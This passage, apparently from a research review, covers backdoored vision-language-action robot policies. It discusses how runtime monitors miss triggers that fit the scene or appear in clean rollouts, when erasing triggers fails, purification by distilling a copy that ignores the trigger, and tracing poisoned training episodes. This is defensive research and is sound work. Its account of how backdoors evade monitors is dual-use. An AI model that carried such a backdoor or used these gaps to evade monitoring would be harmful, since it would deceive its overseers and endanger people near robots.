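Monitors do worse when the trigger looks as though it belongs in the scene. Li and colleagues found that Bera suppressed a red bottle cap trigger less well than a checkerboard or a circular block, which they attribute to the cap fitting in with the scene. The industrial defence relies on triggers lying away from the task. It leaves the part of the image showing the object to be picked up untouched, so it would miss a trigger attached to that object. The researchers suggest using depth measurements to find unexpected changes on the surfaces of task objects.

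Some triggers can't be erased safely even if the monitor finds them. If a mug activates the backdoor and the robot's job is to move that mug, the policy can't do the job using an image with the mug erased. Fu and colleagues say TrustVLA can't repair such cases and recommend that the robot stop. They say the same of triggers that affect the whole image, such as a colour filter. Erasing part of an image also can't remove a trigger phrase from the instruction.

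Erasing an object from the robot's view also creates a hazard that these studies don't measure. The purple block is still on the table after TrustVLA has painted over it in the image, and the policy may steer the arm into it. Where people work nearby, stopping the robot seems safer than letting it continue with an edited view.

Another weak point is the collection of clean rollouts. If the trigger is in view during some of them, the monitor will learn to treat the backdoor's effects as normal. Bera's use of successful episodes offers some protection, because an activated backdoor usually makes the task fail. TMT accepts failed rollouts as long as they contain no trigger, but the defender can't always know whether they contain one.

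### Removing the backdoor after an alarm

An alarm that identifies the trigger object makes a more permanent repair possible. *TMT* proposes what it calls purification, in which the backdoored policy teaches a copy of itself to ignore the trigger. The team sets up two matching scenes, one with the trigger and one without. The original policy $\pi$ chooses its actions from the clean scene, and the robot carries out the same actions in both. The copy $\pi_\psi$ learns to reproduce those actions from either view by minimising

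$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert\pi_\psi(o,u)-\pi(o,u)\rVert^2+\lVert\pi_\psi(\tilde o,u)-\pi(o,u)\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $o$ is the clean observation, $\tilde o$ is the matching one with the trigger, and $u$ is the instruction. The method needs no trusted policy because the backdoored one behaves well when the trigger is absent.

In preliminary tests on the long LIBERO tasks, success with the trigger present rose from almost zero to 92.2% for BadVLA, 94.8% for GoBA and 95.5% for DropVLA. Success without the trigger changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. But the team trained each copy on the trigger it was meant to ignore, so the results don't show that purification would remove a second, undiscovered backdoor. Purification is also easier in a simulator, where two scenes can be kept exactly synchronized.

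### From an alarm to the poisoned episodes

A team that has the training data can use the alarm to find out where the backdoor came from. Attribution methods seem to need a recording of the backdoor in action to work well, and the alarm provides one, which an audit before deployment can't. The robot should therefore save the camera images, the instruction and the actions from every rollout that sets off an alarm.

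TrustVLA and Bera both mark a region of the image. The quickest check is to take the object shown in that region and search the recordings for it with an object detector. If the object appears in only a handful of episodes, someone can watch them all in a few minutes.

If the object is common or the marked region is unclear, data attribution can rank the episodes instead. Agia and colleagues' method needs only one saved copy of the policy. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes how to use the same kind of influence score to estimate, without retraining, how the policy would behave if one training example were left out. An investigator could use this to estimate how removing each episode would change the log-probability of the planted actions in the rollout that raised the alarm. The episodes whose removal would make those actions much less likely are the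 most suspect.

Security researchers have built similar tools for classifiers, called poison forensics. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) describes one that starts from a single misclassified input and repeatedly clusters and prunes the training data until it isolates the examples responsible. The paper found that this tool and a related influence-based one performed worse when the training data were unbalanced, as pooled robot data usually are. Its own method, like *UTrace* (2024), looks for the source of the poison rather than individual examples. That would suit a shared robot dataset, where one bad contributor may have supplied several poisoned episodes.

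The monitor might also help find poisoned training episodes. A team could run the recorded images from every episode through the policy and see which ones set off the alarm. Nobody appears to have tested this on a backdoored robot policy. The method could also work for clean-label poisoning, where the recorded actions are correct, because it depends on how the policy responds to the trigger.
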